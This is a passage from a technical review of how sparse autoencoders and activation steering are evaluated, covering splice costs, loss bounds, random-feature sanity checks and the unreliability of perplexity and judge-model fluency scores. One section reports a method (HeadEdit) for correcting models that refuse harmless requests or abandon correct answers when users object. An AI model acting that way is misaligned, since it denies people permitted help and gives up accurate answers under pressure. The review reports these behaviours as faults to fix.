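In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) made this objection and proposed measuring the damage in pretraining compute instead. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. Its loss recovered was 98.2%. They found that training a language model to the same loss as the spliced GPT-4 would take 10% of the pretraining compute used for GPT-4.

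The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The table uses an invented but typical curve, $L = 1.7 + 0.3\,c^{-0.15}$, where $c$ is compute as a share of the original model's. The loss with zeros is 12.0 nats, as before.

| Equivalent compute | Loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.000 | none | 100% |
| 10% | 2.124 | 13% | 98.8% |
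| 1% | 2.299 | 35% | 97.0% |
| 0.35% | 2.400 | 49% | 96.0% |

On this curve, the model that scored 96% predicts text about as well as one trained with less than 1/200 of the compute. The curve also shows why the same rise in loss matters more in a stronger model. A rise of 0.124 nats is equivalent to cutting the full model's training compute to 10%, but for a model that started at 2.299 nats, it is equivalent to cutting training compute to only about 29%.

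Converting losses to compute requires a scaling curve for models of the same design trained on the same kind of data. Gao and colleagues had a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but most researchers have nothing similar for the models they study. The conversion also matches models only on average loss. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would probably lack rare facts and difficult skills, while a spliced model lacks whatever its SAE fails to reconstruct, which may be different. The 10% figure is therefore a better guide than 98.2% to how much the spliced model has lost, but researchers can't tell from either figure which facts or skills are missing.

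### Splice costs in nine models

The simplest option is to report the increase in loss, in nats, next to the original loss. The table does this for each of the nine models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAEs are fairly small, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions and at most 64 features active at a time. They reconstruct the residual stream in the middle of each model and were trained and tested on short passages from Wikipedia. The last column gives the increase for a bypass SAE, a modified SAE described below.

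| Model | Original loss (nats) | Splice cost (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Cost with bypass (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8% | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 19% | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 17% | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 11% | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 27% | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9% | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12% | 0.065 |
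| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 9% | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% | 0.078 |

The Pythia models were all trained on about the same amount of text, so comparing their sizes roughly compares their training compute. Inserting an SAE at one layer of Pythia-6.9B raises its loss by 0.238 nats to 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. The increase is large enough to cancel the benefit of making the model about five times larger. This is the worst case in the table, and a larger SAE would probably do better.

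In one case from the same paper, the loss is a much better guide than another common measure, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains. In many models, a few tokens have enormous values, called massive activations, in a few dimensions. These make most of the variance lie along a single direction, which an SAE can reconstruct almost perfectly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for 99.888% of the variance. The SAE fails to explain 33% of the remaining 0.112%, but that is only 0.037% of the total, so its explained variance is still 99.96%. Splicing the reconstruction into the model nevertheless raises perplexity by 12%, because the later layers also depend on the other directions.

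To address this, the bypass SAE removes the dominant direction, reconstructs what remains, and then adds back the original component along that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this lowered the unexplained share of the other directions from 33% to 22% and reduced the degradation caused by splicing by 44%. In the other eight models, the degradation fell by between 0.6% and 10.6%.

### Whether the errors are worse than random ones

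The harm done by splicing in a reconstruction is hard to judge without knowing how much harm another error of the same size would do. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes a surprising result that Gurnee obtained earlier that year. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens, replacing each residual stream activation with its SAE reconstruction in one condition and with a random point equally far from the original activation in the other.

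The reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence from the original model's predictions as random errors did, depending on the layer, and raised the loss roughly two to four times as much. With SAEs for attention head outputs, the KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7 times as large.

Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap between SAE errors and random errors. SAEs tend to produce reconstructions that are too short, but correcting their length did not close the gap. SAE errors at successive positions might reinforce one another, as independent random errors would not, but the gap remained when only one position in the text received a reconstruction. A few disastrous tokens did not account for the average either, because the whole distribution of KL divergences had shifted. On single tokens, many reconstructions still did only about as much harm as a typical random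 error, while many others did far more. The size of the gap did not correlate with how rare a token was.

One plausible explanation is that a random error has only a small component along any particular direction that a later layer uses. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so this component is typically $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 3.6%, of the error's length. The rest is spread over hundreds of other directions, most of which may matter little. When an SAE omits a feature, its error points along that feature, so if later layers use the feature, the full error affects them.

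If this explanation is right, the random errors were an unusually mild comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, instead took the difference between two randomly chosen real activations and moved the original activation in that direction, along which activations really do vary. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared with this baseline, which means SAE errors are more harmful than errors in arbitrary directions but no more harmful than errors in realistic ones.

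The replies remove the reason for calling the errors pathological, but splicing in the reconstructions still increases the model's loss by as much as before. They also show that one error can have several times the effect of another of the same length, so the distance between an activation and its reconstruction cannot replace the splicing test. Gao and colleagues found a smooth relationship between squared reconstruction error and both loss and KL divergence when they varied only the number of features, but it could break down when they changed the number of active features after training.

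A separate objection to KL divergence is that some of the changes only it detects, such as the earlier example of two tokens exchanging probabilities, may be noise that doesn't need explaining. If splicing makes the correct token much less likely, the reconstruction has probably lost information the model used, but changes in the relative probabilities of unlikely continuations are harder to interpret. On this view, a good SAE could have a sizeable KL divergence.

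The objection is weaker when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the original model completes a sentence with a common misconception and the spliced model completes it with a different mistake. The correct token may be equally improbable in both, leaving the loss unchanged, even though the spliced model no longer reproduces the misconception a researcher wanted to explain. Gurnee's result also holds under either measure, because the gap appeared in the loss as well. The objection does show that the right measure depends on what the SAE is for. Loss is enough for explaining how the model predicts correctly, but explaining its mistakes also requires KL divergence.

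### Attempts to reduce the cost

Engels and colleagues found signs that there is a limit to how much a larger SAE can reduce the loss added by splicing in its reconstructions. Working with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation with a linear formula. The formula accounted for about half of the error vector, though the share varied widely between SAEs. At the middle layers they examined, the unpredicted part stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features stayed fixed. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Both parts of the error raised the loss in proportion to their size, so if the pattern continues, some of the added loss will remain however many features an SAE has.

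Choosing the feature values by a more careful search for each activation, instead of relying on the encoder, shrank the unpredictable half only slightly. Using a linear transformation of the reconstructions from earlier layers shrank it more.

Researchers can also train an SAE directly on the loss of the spliced model, so that it learns to reconstruct what the later layers use instead of whatever has the most variance. A small increase in loss after splicing is then weaker evidence that the SAE is faithful to the original model, because its reconstructions could produce the right predictions through computations the original model never performs. Researchers would have to check separately that the reconstructions still resemble real activations.

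Another approach keeps the SAE fixed and trains the language model, for instance through a small set of added weights, until it predicts text well from the reconstructions. The later layers can learn to compensate for what the SAE leaves out, so the loss falls even though the reconstructions are no more accurate. Because this training changes the model, an explanation of the original model is only as good as the adapted model's resemblance to it, which the improved loss does not measure. Comparing the two models' output distributions by KL divergence would be a start. If the purpose is instead to obtain a usable model with readable features, the change matters much less, and the loss is the right thing to improve.

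For steering and editing, researchers can avoid the splice cost altogether by keeping the SAE's error. In a grammar experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the aim was to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". The edited activation was

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in J} (z_j^{\text{new}} - z_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $J$ is the set of features to change, $z_j$ and $z_j^{\text{new}}$ are a feature's old and new values, and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its direction in the decoder. If no value changes, $\mathbf{x}'$ equals $\mathbf{x}$ and the model's output is identical to the original's. This is sensible for editing, since the edit's effects are no longer mixed up with the reconstruction error. It also means that an unchanged perplexity with no edit in place is guaranteed, and would be just as unchanged with a useless SAE. The bypass SAE is a milder version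 of the same idea, because it passes one direction of the original activation around the features.

### Spliced models on longer texts and on questions

Average loss on short passages may not predict how well a spliced model does on longer ones. In 2024 tests cited by Engels and colleagues, Anders and Bloom examined SAEs for GPT-2 small that were trained on sequences of 128 tokens. They ran the spliced model on ordinary web text of up to 1,024 tokens and recorded the loss at each position. Splicing raised the loss moderately up to about the 128th token. Beyond that the increase grew steeply, most of all for SAEs in the early layers. The SAEs also stopped being sparse, activating many more features than they had been trained to use.

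This failure showed clearly in the loss once the test text was long enough and early and late positions were not averaged together. Many evaluations use short sequences. Gao and colleagues used a context of 64 tokens throughout, and the loss increases measured by splicing reconstructions into nine models came from passages of at most 128 tokens. Those increases are sound measurements for short text, but they do not establish what would happen in a document of several pages.

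Anders and Bloom then gave the spliced model two sets of 1,000 questions. In LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, the unmodified GPT-2 small got 26.6% right. SAEs lowered accuracy only a little in the early layers but appreciably in the late ones. In part of the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing noun in the next one. The unmodified model got 41.9% right. Here the early-layer SAEs did more damage, reducing accuracy to about zero, while with SAEs in the later layers the model kept about two-thirds of its original accuracy.

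The difference is probably due to length, since the passages in the second test are much longer than anything the SAEs were trained on. An early-layer SAE tested only on LAMBADA would have seemed nearly harmless. The results come from one small, old model and one family of SAEs, and training on longer sequences might remove the problem. Still, they show that conclusions about the same SAE can depend heavily on the kind of question used to test it.

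Anders and Bloom also compared loss with correctness on LAMBADA. They sorted the questions into four groups, according to whether both models, neither model, only the original or only the spliced model answered correctly. The change in loss over the whole prompt had roughly the same distribution in all four groups, so it was little help in telling which answers would change. The change in the correct word's probability was much more closely related to the outcome, but there were exceptions. In a few cases the spliced model gave the correct word less probability than the original did, yet answered correctly where the original had been wrong, because the probabilities of the competing words had fallen even further.

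Such tests are still uncommon compared with reports of loss. They are also harder to interpret when several SAEs are in place at once, which is necessary for following features from layer to layer. Anders and Bloom found that splicing in an SAE at an early layer tended to make the reconstructions at later layers less accurate, so the total degradation from several SAEs may not equal the sum of the degradation each causes alone.

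### A certificate for the spliced model

All of these results are measurements on particular samples of text. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a guarantee that extends to new text from the same source. The guarantee is an upper limit on the original model's expected loss, calculated using the spliced model, and it holds with a probability the researcher chooses, such as 95%.

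The procedure begins with a calibration text. The researcher lists every feature that is among the $k$ strongest at some point in this text, and from then on allows the SAE to use only the features on the list. On $N$ new sequences the researcher measures three quantities:

- $\hat{R}$, the loss of the model spliced with this restricted SAE;
- $\hat{\epsilon}$, the average size of the difference between the original model's loss and that of the model spliced with the unrestricted SAE, taken one sequence at a time;
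- $\hat{\eta}$, the share of inputs that call for a feature missing from the list.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the original model's expected loss $R$ then satisfies

$$R \le \hat{R} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \Delta\left(2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2N}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest amount by which two losses can differ. To keep it finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix a small share of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions, so that no token's probability can reach zero. The last term is a margin for sampling error, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second quantity averages the absolute values of the differences, so an improvement on one sequence cannot cancel a deterioration on another, although improvements and deteriorations on individual tokens within a sequence still can.

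The original model's loss can be measured directly, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a direct bound would be tighter. They use the indirect bound because it can be low only if the spliced model predicts well and stays close to the original. They call a certificate "non-vacuous" if it is below the loss of a predictor that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and they obtained non-vacuous certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

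A predictor that uses no context, and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, would easily beat a uniform guess. For GPT-2, a uniform guess has a perplexity of 50,257, while the model's actual perplexity on the Wikipedia passages in the table above is about 52. Suppose a GPT-2-like model has a loss of 4.0 nats and splicing raises it to 6.5 on every sequence, with or without the restriction on features. Perplexity then rises twelvefold, from 55 to 665. The first two terms of the bound add up to $6.5 + 2.5 = 9.0$ nats. With 10,000 sequences, a 95% guarantee and a 1% share of uniform guessing, $\Delta$ is about 15.4 nats and the sampling margin is 0.68. If 1% of inputs need a missing feature, that adds 0.15. The total is 9.83 nats, which is below the 10.82 nats of a uniform guess, so this badly damaged model would have a non-vacuous certificate.

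The bound's value is more informative than the fact that it passes. In Llama-3-8B, the bound was much lower for SAEs in the later layers, mainly because their reconstructions were more accurate and the remaining layers amplified the errors less. In GPT-2 Small, it differed little between layers. But the sampling margin limits how finely SAEs can be compared. The margin of 0.68 nats in the example is nearly three times the largest splice cost in the table of nine models, and reducing it to 0.07 would take a million sequences. For judging a good SAE, the plain splice cost on the same data is more precise. The certificate adds a strict guarantee that the damage on new text stays within wide limits.

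### Random features that preserve the output

Even if replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions did not raise perplexity at all, that would not prove the SAE had found anything meaningful. A device that copies each activation would also leave perplexity unchanged, and it explains nothing. SAEs avoid this by allowing only a few features to be active at a time, but Gao and colleagues point out that this limit is not enough in principle. An SAE with unlimited features could dedicate one to every possible activation and reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature, but its features would reveal no structure.

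Nobody builds SAEs of unlimited size, so the practical question is whether ordinary ones can do well with features that mean little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. Their main experiments used the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of web text, and they compared normally trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

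- The *frozen decoder* keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, so that training can only change when the features are active and how strongly.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine which activations each feature responds to, and trains the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

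The model's loss and KL divergence were only modestly worse with the two fully frozen SAEs spliced in than with trained SAEs. The soft-frozen version closely matched trained SAEs of the older ReLU type and sometimes did better. An SAE can therefore keep the loss close to the original model's even when its features had little or no chance to learn directions from the model.

The restricted SAEs reconstructed the activations less well than the normal ones. With the newer JumpReLU design and about 160 active features, the normal SAE explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen one 79%, the frozen encoder about 60% and the frozen decoder 58%. Normal training was significantly better on this measure in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, but much of that improvement may make little difference to the loss.

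Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have confirmed, that an encoder with tens of thousands of random directions can learn to pick a small set that adds up to almost any activation. The soft-frozen result needs careful interpretation because a minimum similarity of 0.8 leaves the decoder more freedom than the name suggests. A direction of length 1 that exactly meets this limit is 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a direction at right angles to it, which training can choose freely. A feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with something real in the model. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the free part to 0.31. A different type of SAE still explained 69% of the variance at that limit, compared with 79% at 0.8 and 85% without a limit. The fully frozen decoder has no such freedom, so its modest loss of fidelity is clearer evidence, even though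 its results are worse.

An experiment with artificial data shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of their features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some active much more often than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequently active. This is another example of dilution in an average, because a rarely active feature contributes little to the total error. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

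An increase in loss when an SAE's reconstruction is spliced into the model also doesn't show that the SAE found the wrong features. It may have identified the right ones but estimated their strengths imperfectly, especially when many are active at once and interfere with one another. A small increase shows that the reconstruction carries the information needed for prediction on the test text, whatever its features mean. To get evidence about the features themselves, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions on the same data as any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure. If a new SAE raises the loss by 0.09 nats and its frozen-decoder counterpart raises it by 0.10, the small increase is almost no evidence in favour of the directions the SAE learned. If the counterpart raised the loss by 0.50, that would show that those directions matter for the model's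 predictions.

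## Steered text scored for fluency by a second model

Unlike splicing, steering is meant to change what a model writes, so researchers also need to know whether the new text is good. Many rely on output perplexity. They conclude that the steered text is still fluent if its perplexity under a second model is close to that of unsteered text.

*VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards selected human values, reports an output perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, a ratio of 1.15, and describes this as minimal degradation. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a Qwen model steered towards formal writing had the same ratio, but its completions repeated "singular" and "singularly" over and over. The ratio alone can't distinguish the two cases, though the VISPA text is probably much better, because the paper also reports low-level checks for repetition and gibberish.

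### Perplexity and rated coherence

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured both the perplexity and the coherence of steered text. They wanted to know whether methods for reading a model's activations could also control its output, and they tested four:

- sparse autoencoders;
- the logit lens, which reads an activation as a set of scores for the words in the vocabulary;
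- the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction to the logit lens;
- probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in the activations.

The researchers compared these with ordinary steering vectors and with asking for the topic in the prompt. The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model continued open-ended prompts from a set of 210, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", while the researchers pushed it towards one of ten topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco. The outputs were 30 tokens long, and an intervention counted as successful if the topic word appeared.

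Coherence here means that the text is grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B rated it, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who scored 100 outputs per model without knowing where they came from. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 small to 0.94 for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B also gave lower ratings to text in which a rule-based grammar checker found more errors. By this measure, every method that changed activations did worse than prompting. With the two lenses, the topic word appeared in roughly 50–60% of outputs before coherence dropped more than one point below normal, and the other methods that changed activations did less well.

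The perplexities did not match the coherence ratings of the same text. Bhalla and colleagues called the perplexities unintuitive and gave them little weight. Llama 3.1 8B produced both the ratings and the perplexities, so the mismatch can't be due to one scoring model being weaker than the other.

Their explanation is that perplexity stops being useful when text is very unlike normal writing, especially when it is repetitive. This is a hypothesis they did not test separately, but it fits their outputs, because every method produced repetition at high strength. One steered continuation about a yoga class ended with the word "initially" eight times in a row. If the hypothesis is right, output perplexity is least reliable at the strengths that do the most damage, and a researcher who used it to choose a strength could pick one that makes the model loop.

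### Why repeated text scores well

Repetition is one of the easiest patterns for a language model to continue. Suppose a steered model writes the same word 20 times and a second model scores the result. The probabilities below are invented.

| Occurrence of the word | Probability | Minus log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| 2nd | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| 3rd | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| 4th | 0.60 | 0.511 |
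| 5th | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 6th to 20th | 0.95 each | 0.051 each |

The losses add up to 12.61 nats, an average of 0.63 per token, so the perplexity is 1.88. Ordinary prose might score 20. The first occurrence of the word is very surprising, but its loss is averaged with the much smaller losses of the later ones, so perplexity falls to 1.41 if the word appears 40 times instead of 20. An answer with ten ordinary tokens followed by the 20-word loop would score about 4.1.

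Loops can also hide damage in other answers. Suppose a quarter of a steered model's answers are loops like this one, and the rest are so garbled that their perplexity has risen from 20 to 44. If all the answers are the same length, the overall perplexity is still 20.

Experiments confirm that scoring models assign higher probability to repeated text. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that in over 90% of cases, the model was more likely to produce a sentence if it had already appeared once. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) added meaningless repeats to good sentences and found that perplexity fell significantly, even when only the last token was repeated once.

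The problem predates activation steering. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had an unmodified GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages with different methods of choosing tokens, then scored the continuations with the same model. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop |
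|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which looks for the most probable whole text | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The two methods that favour probable text produce by far the lowest perplexities and the most loops. Random sampling rarely loops, but it sometimes picks very unlikely tokens, and the text drifts into nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human writing, rather than the lowest possible perplexity.

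Aiming for human-level perplexity is an improvement, but a researcher who accepts any score within a normal range can still accept text that loops. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* discards text whose perplexity is more than ten times the unsteered level, and the "singularly singular" text passed easily. Setting a minimum would not have caught it either, because the wording varied a little from one repeat to the next, which kept perplexity near normal. Changing the scoring model didn't help, since two scorers agreed.

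### Good writing that scores badly

Good text also gets a higher perplexity when its style is unusual. Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write about particular concepts. Asked to describe a sound, with socks as the concept, the model wrote: "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". This is fluent and answers the request, but few writers would compare a sound to a sock, so a scoring model gives the sentence a low probability. In a 13-word sentence, one apt word with a probability of 0.002, where a plain one would have had 0.2, raises perplexity by 42%.

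Steering often aims to produce unusual text. If a model is steered towards poetry or archaic English, its output should become less predictable to a scoring model that assigns higher probability to ordinary prose. A rise in perplexity could therefore mean that the steering worked, that it damaged the text, or both.

Text can also be too predictable without looping. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) trained several models to rewrite AI-generated text in a more human style and scored the results with GPT-2. The human-written reference texts had a perplexity of 23.69. Two versions of BART came close, at 26.69 and 27.15, while Mistral-7B scored 9.03. Lower perplexity therefore isn't always better, since Mistral's rewrites scored well below the human texts they were supposed to resemble. Part of the gap may reflect a more formal register, which isn't a fault in itself.

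Macocco and colleagues compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and had a larger model judge the fluency of the outputs. Across the 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0.

Perplexity may still be useful despite this result. A rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall, but here both fluent text and loops had low perplexity, and both anomalous and ornate text had high perplexity. If researchers removed the loops first, perplexity might well help them find scrambled text among the rest. The correlation also uses averages over many outputs, so it doesn't measure how well perplexity ranks individual texts.

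### Steered answers to exam questions

Fluent text can also be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering a model's style affects its answers to factual questions. The test used 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with three from each of its 57 subjects. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, had to reason in writing before choosing an answer.

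The researchers wrote 14 steering requests, such as to be funny, concise, empathetic or misleading. For each request, Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, generated examples with and without the requested behaviour, found SAE features that distinguished them, and set new values for those features. Each model answered every question under four conditions: no steering, the request in the prompt, Auto Steer, and both together. This produced 9,576 responses per model. GPT-4o-mini rated each response for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

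| Model and condition | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsteered | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, unsteered | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

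Compared with no steering, Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 17.8 percentage points and the larger one's by 12.1. Prompting did not lower either model's accuracy, though it changed behaviour less. The loss from steering varied widely between requests. The 8B model answered 60.8% of questions correctly when steered to be concise and 24.7% when steered to be educational, which is about what guessing among four options would give.

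Some of the drop in accuracy may come from missing answer tags rather than lost knowledge. Models had to mark their final answer with a tag, and Sprejer and colleagues counted a response without a valid tag as wrong. They found that missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. Counting these responses as wrong makes sense for someone who needs an answer, but a researcher who wants to know whether steering removed facts from the model would also need the accuracy among tagged responses.

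Coherence and correctness were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 in both models. Responses rated least coherent were correct 30–35% of the time, and those rated most coherent were correct 70–90% of the time, so a coherence rating can't replace checking the answers.

The study provides good evidence that this kind of steering did damage, but it didn't measure perplexity, so it provides no evidence that perplexity would have missed the damage. In the 8B model, where most steered responses had serious faults, perplexity could have risen if the text was scrambled or fallen if it looped. Perplexity is more likely to have missed the damage in the 70B model, because the steered responses were mostly readable and choosing option B instead of C changes only a token or two in a page of reasoning. The code is public, so someone could rerun the experiment and measure perplexity.

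The results also come from one steering tool at its default strength. A weaker setting might have changed behaviour nearly as much with less loss of quality. The researchers didn't check GPT-4o-mini's ratings against human ones, but the accuracy figures don't depend on those ratings.

### Text that the unedited model finds probable

*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses output perplexity more carefully than most papers do. Its method edits a model's final activation, just before the model converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The method compares pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts to find a few directions along which the final activations differ, then shrinks, removes or reverses the activation's component along those directions. The aim is to correct three behaviors: refusing harmless requests, calling tools such as calculators when none is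 needed, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects.

To check the quality of the resulting text, they had the unedited model score it from the second token onwards:

$$\text{tail perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t \ge 2} \log p_{\text{base}}(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the response, $p_{\text{base}}$ is the unedited model's probability, and $N$ is the number of tokens scored. Across four models and the three habits, every value was below 2.51. Most were somewhat higher than those for the unedited model's own responses. The paper prints seven pairs of responses next to these figures, so readers can judge some of the text themselves.

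The low values are much less impressive given how the models generated the text. The edit applied only to the first token of each response, and the models used greedy decoding. From the second token on, the unedited model therefore chose its most probable token and the same model scored that choice, so no other token at that position could have received a higher probability. In experiments by Holtzman and colleagues, greedy text from GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 1.50, even though most of it ended in loops.

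Tail perplexity could still have been high if the edited first token had made the model's later predictions less certain, and the small increases suggest that this happened slightly. As a control, researchers could replace the first token with, for example, the model's second most likely token, continue with greedy decoding, and score the rest in the same way. Similar results would mean that the low values came from greedy decoding rather than a well-chosen edit.

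The score also omits the one token that the edit changed directly. In one example, a user asks whom Betty Callaway coached from 1978 to 1984 and doubts that it was the skaters Torvill and Dean. The unedited Qwen3-4B outputs that she was not a coach at the time. The edited model gives the right answer, but its response begins mid-sentence with "question is about who were coached". This flaw is trivial compared with the corrected fact, but it occurs at the only position where the edit acted directly.

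He and colleagues acknowledge that tail perplexity does not isolate fluency, since differences may reflect changes in content, wording or length. They still conclude from the scores and examples together that ordinary text quality was preserved. The examples are stronger evidence than the scores because a reader can see that they are not loops, but seven selected responses can't establish how often steering damages the text.

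The paper also reports a side effect that no fluency score would show. On Qwen3-4B, the edit reduced tool calls from 99.7% to 80.9% of the cases where a tool was needed, and a model that guesses when it should have used a calculator can still write a fluent sentence. The edit also reduced unnecessary calls, from 97.8% to 52.9% of the cases where no tool was needed. Overall, the model made the right decision 66.1% of the time instead of 57.0%, so the trade may be worth making.

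### Judge models and repetition counts

Judge models can assess whether text is relevant and makes sense, which perplexity can't, but they also make mistakes. In the study by Bhalla and colleagues, the judge gave a coherence score of 5 both to the text that ended with "initially" repeated eight times and to a readable passage about yoga and meditation, produced by the same method at a better strength. A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings over 100 outputs and still be wrong for individual texts.

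How well judges agree with people also depends on what they are rating. Macocco and colleagues scored about 1,200 outputs themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and compared their scores with the judge's on a scale from 0 to 2. For fluency, the two agreed exactly on 1,004 outputs and differed by two points on only 15. Agreement was worse on whether the text followed the prompt. The judge gave 176 outputs two points where the human raters gave one, mostly for text that restated the request. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief".

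The judge's instructions can prevent some errors. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses a fluency rubric that lists pathological repetition as a fault. The rubric also instructs the judge not to penalise text for stopping mid-sentence, because the experiment cuts every response off at a fixed length. Without that instruction, a judge might mark down every output, steered or not, and make real differences harder to see. The total score is zero if fluency or either of two other ratings is zero, so an unreadable response can't score well by mentioning the right concept often.

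Repetition is easy to measure without a judge. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Macocco and colleagues found that it had a rank correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency, the highest of the simple measures they tried. One of their models, steered toward the concept "carrot", repeated the sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Two copies of it contain 20 words but only six different ones, a ratio of 0.30, and the ratio falls further with each repetition. The sentence about the sock has a ratio of 0.92.

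However, shuffling the words of the sock sentence would leave its type-token ratio unchanged, and perplexity would easily detect the shuffling. Repetition counts and perplexity are therefore more useful together than either is alone. Macocco and colleagues point out that the type-token ratio may also work less well on future steering methods if those methods damage text in subtler ways than repeating the target word.

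*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two kinds of measurement in one score:

$$\text{Fluency-Diversity Rate} = \frac{(\text{Dist}_2)^2}{\ln(\text{PPL})}$$

$\text{Dist}_2$ is the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct, and higher scores are better. For the word repeated 20 times, only one of 19 pairs is distinct, so the score is about 0.004 despite the perplexity of 1.88. Varied prose with a $\text{Dist}_2$ of 0.95 and a perplexity of 20 scores 0.30. The formula gives loops low scores, but it still gives higher scores to more predictable text. With equal diversity, text at Mistral's perplexity of 9.03 would score 44% higher than text at the human level of 23.69. Reporting only the combined score also hides whether diversity or perplexity changed.

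All of these numbers depend on text length. Longer texts reuse more words, which lowers the type-token ratio, and they give the scoring model more context, which tends to lower perplexity. In an extreme case from *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long string of nonsense words before a short Chinese sentence reduced perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. If steering changes the length of a model's answers, researchers have to compare passages of equal length before attributing a change in either measure to writing quality.

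## Steering that leaves general scores intact and changes related behaviour

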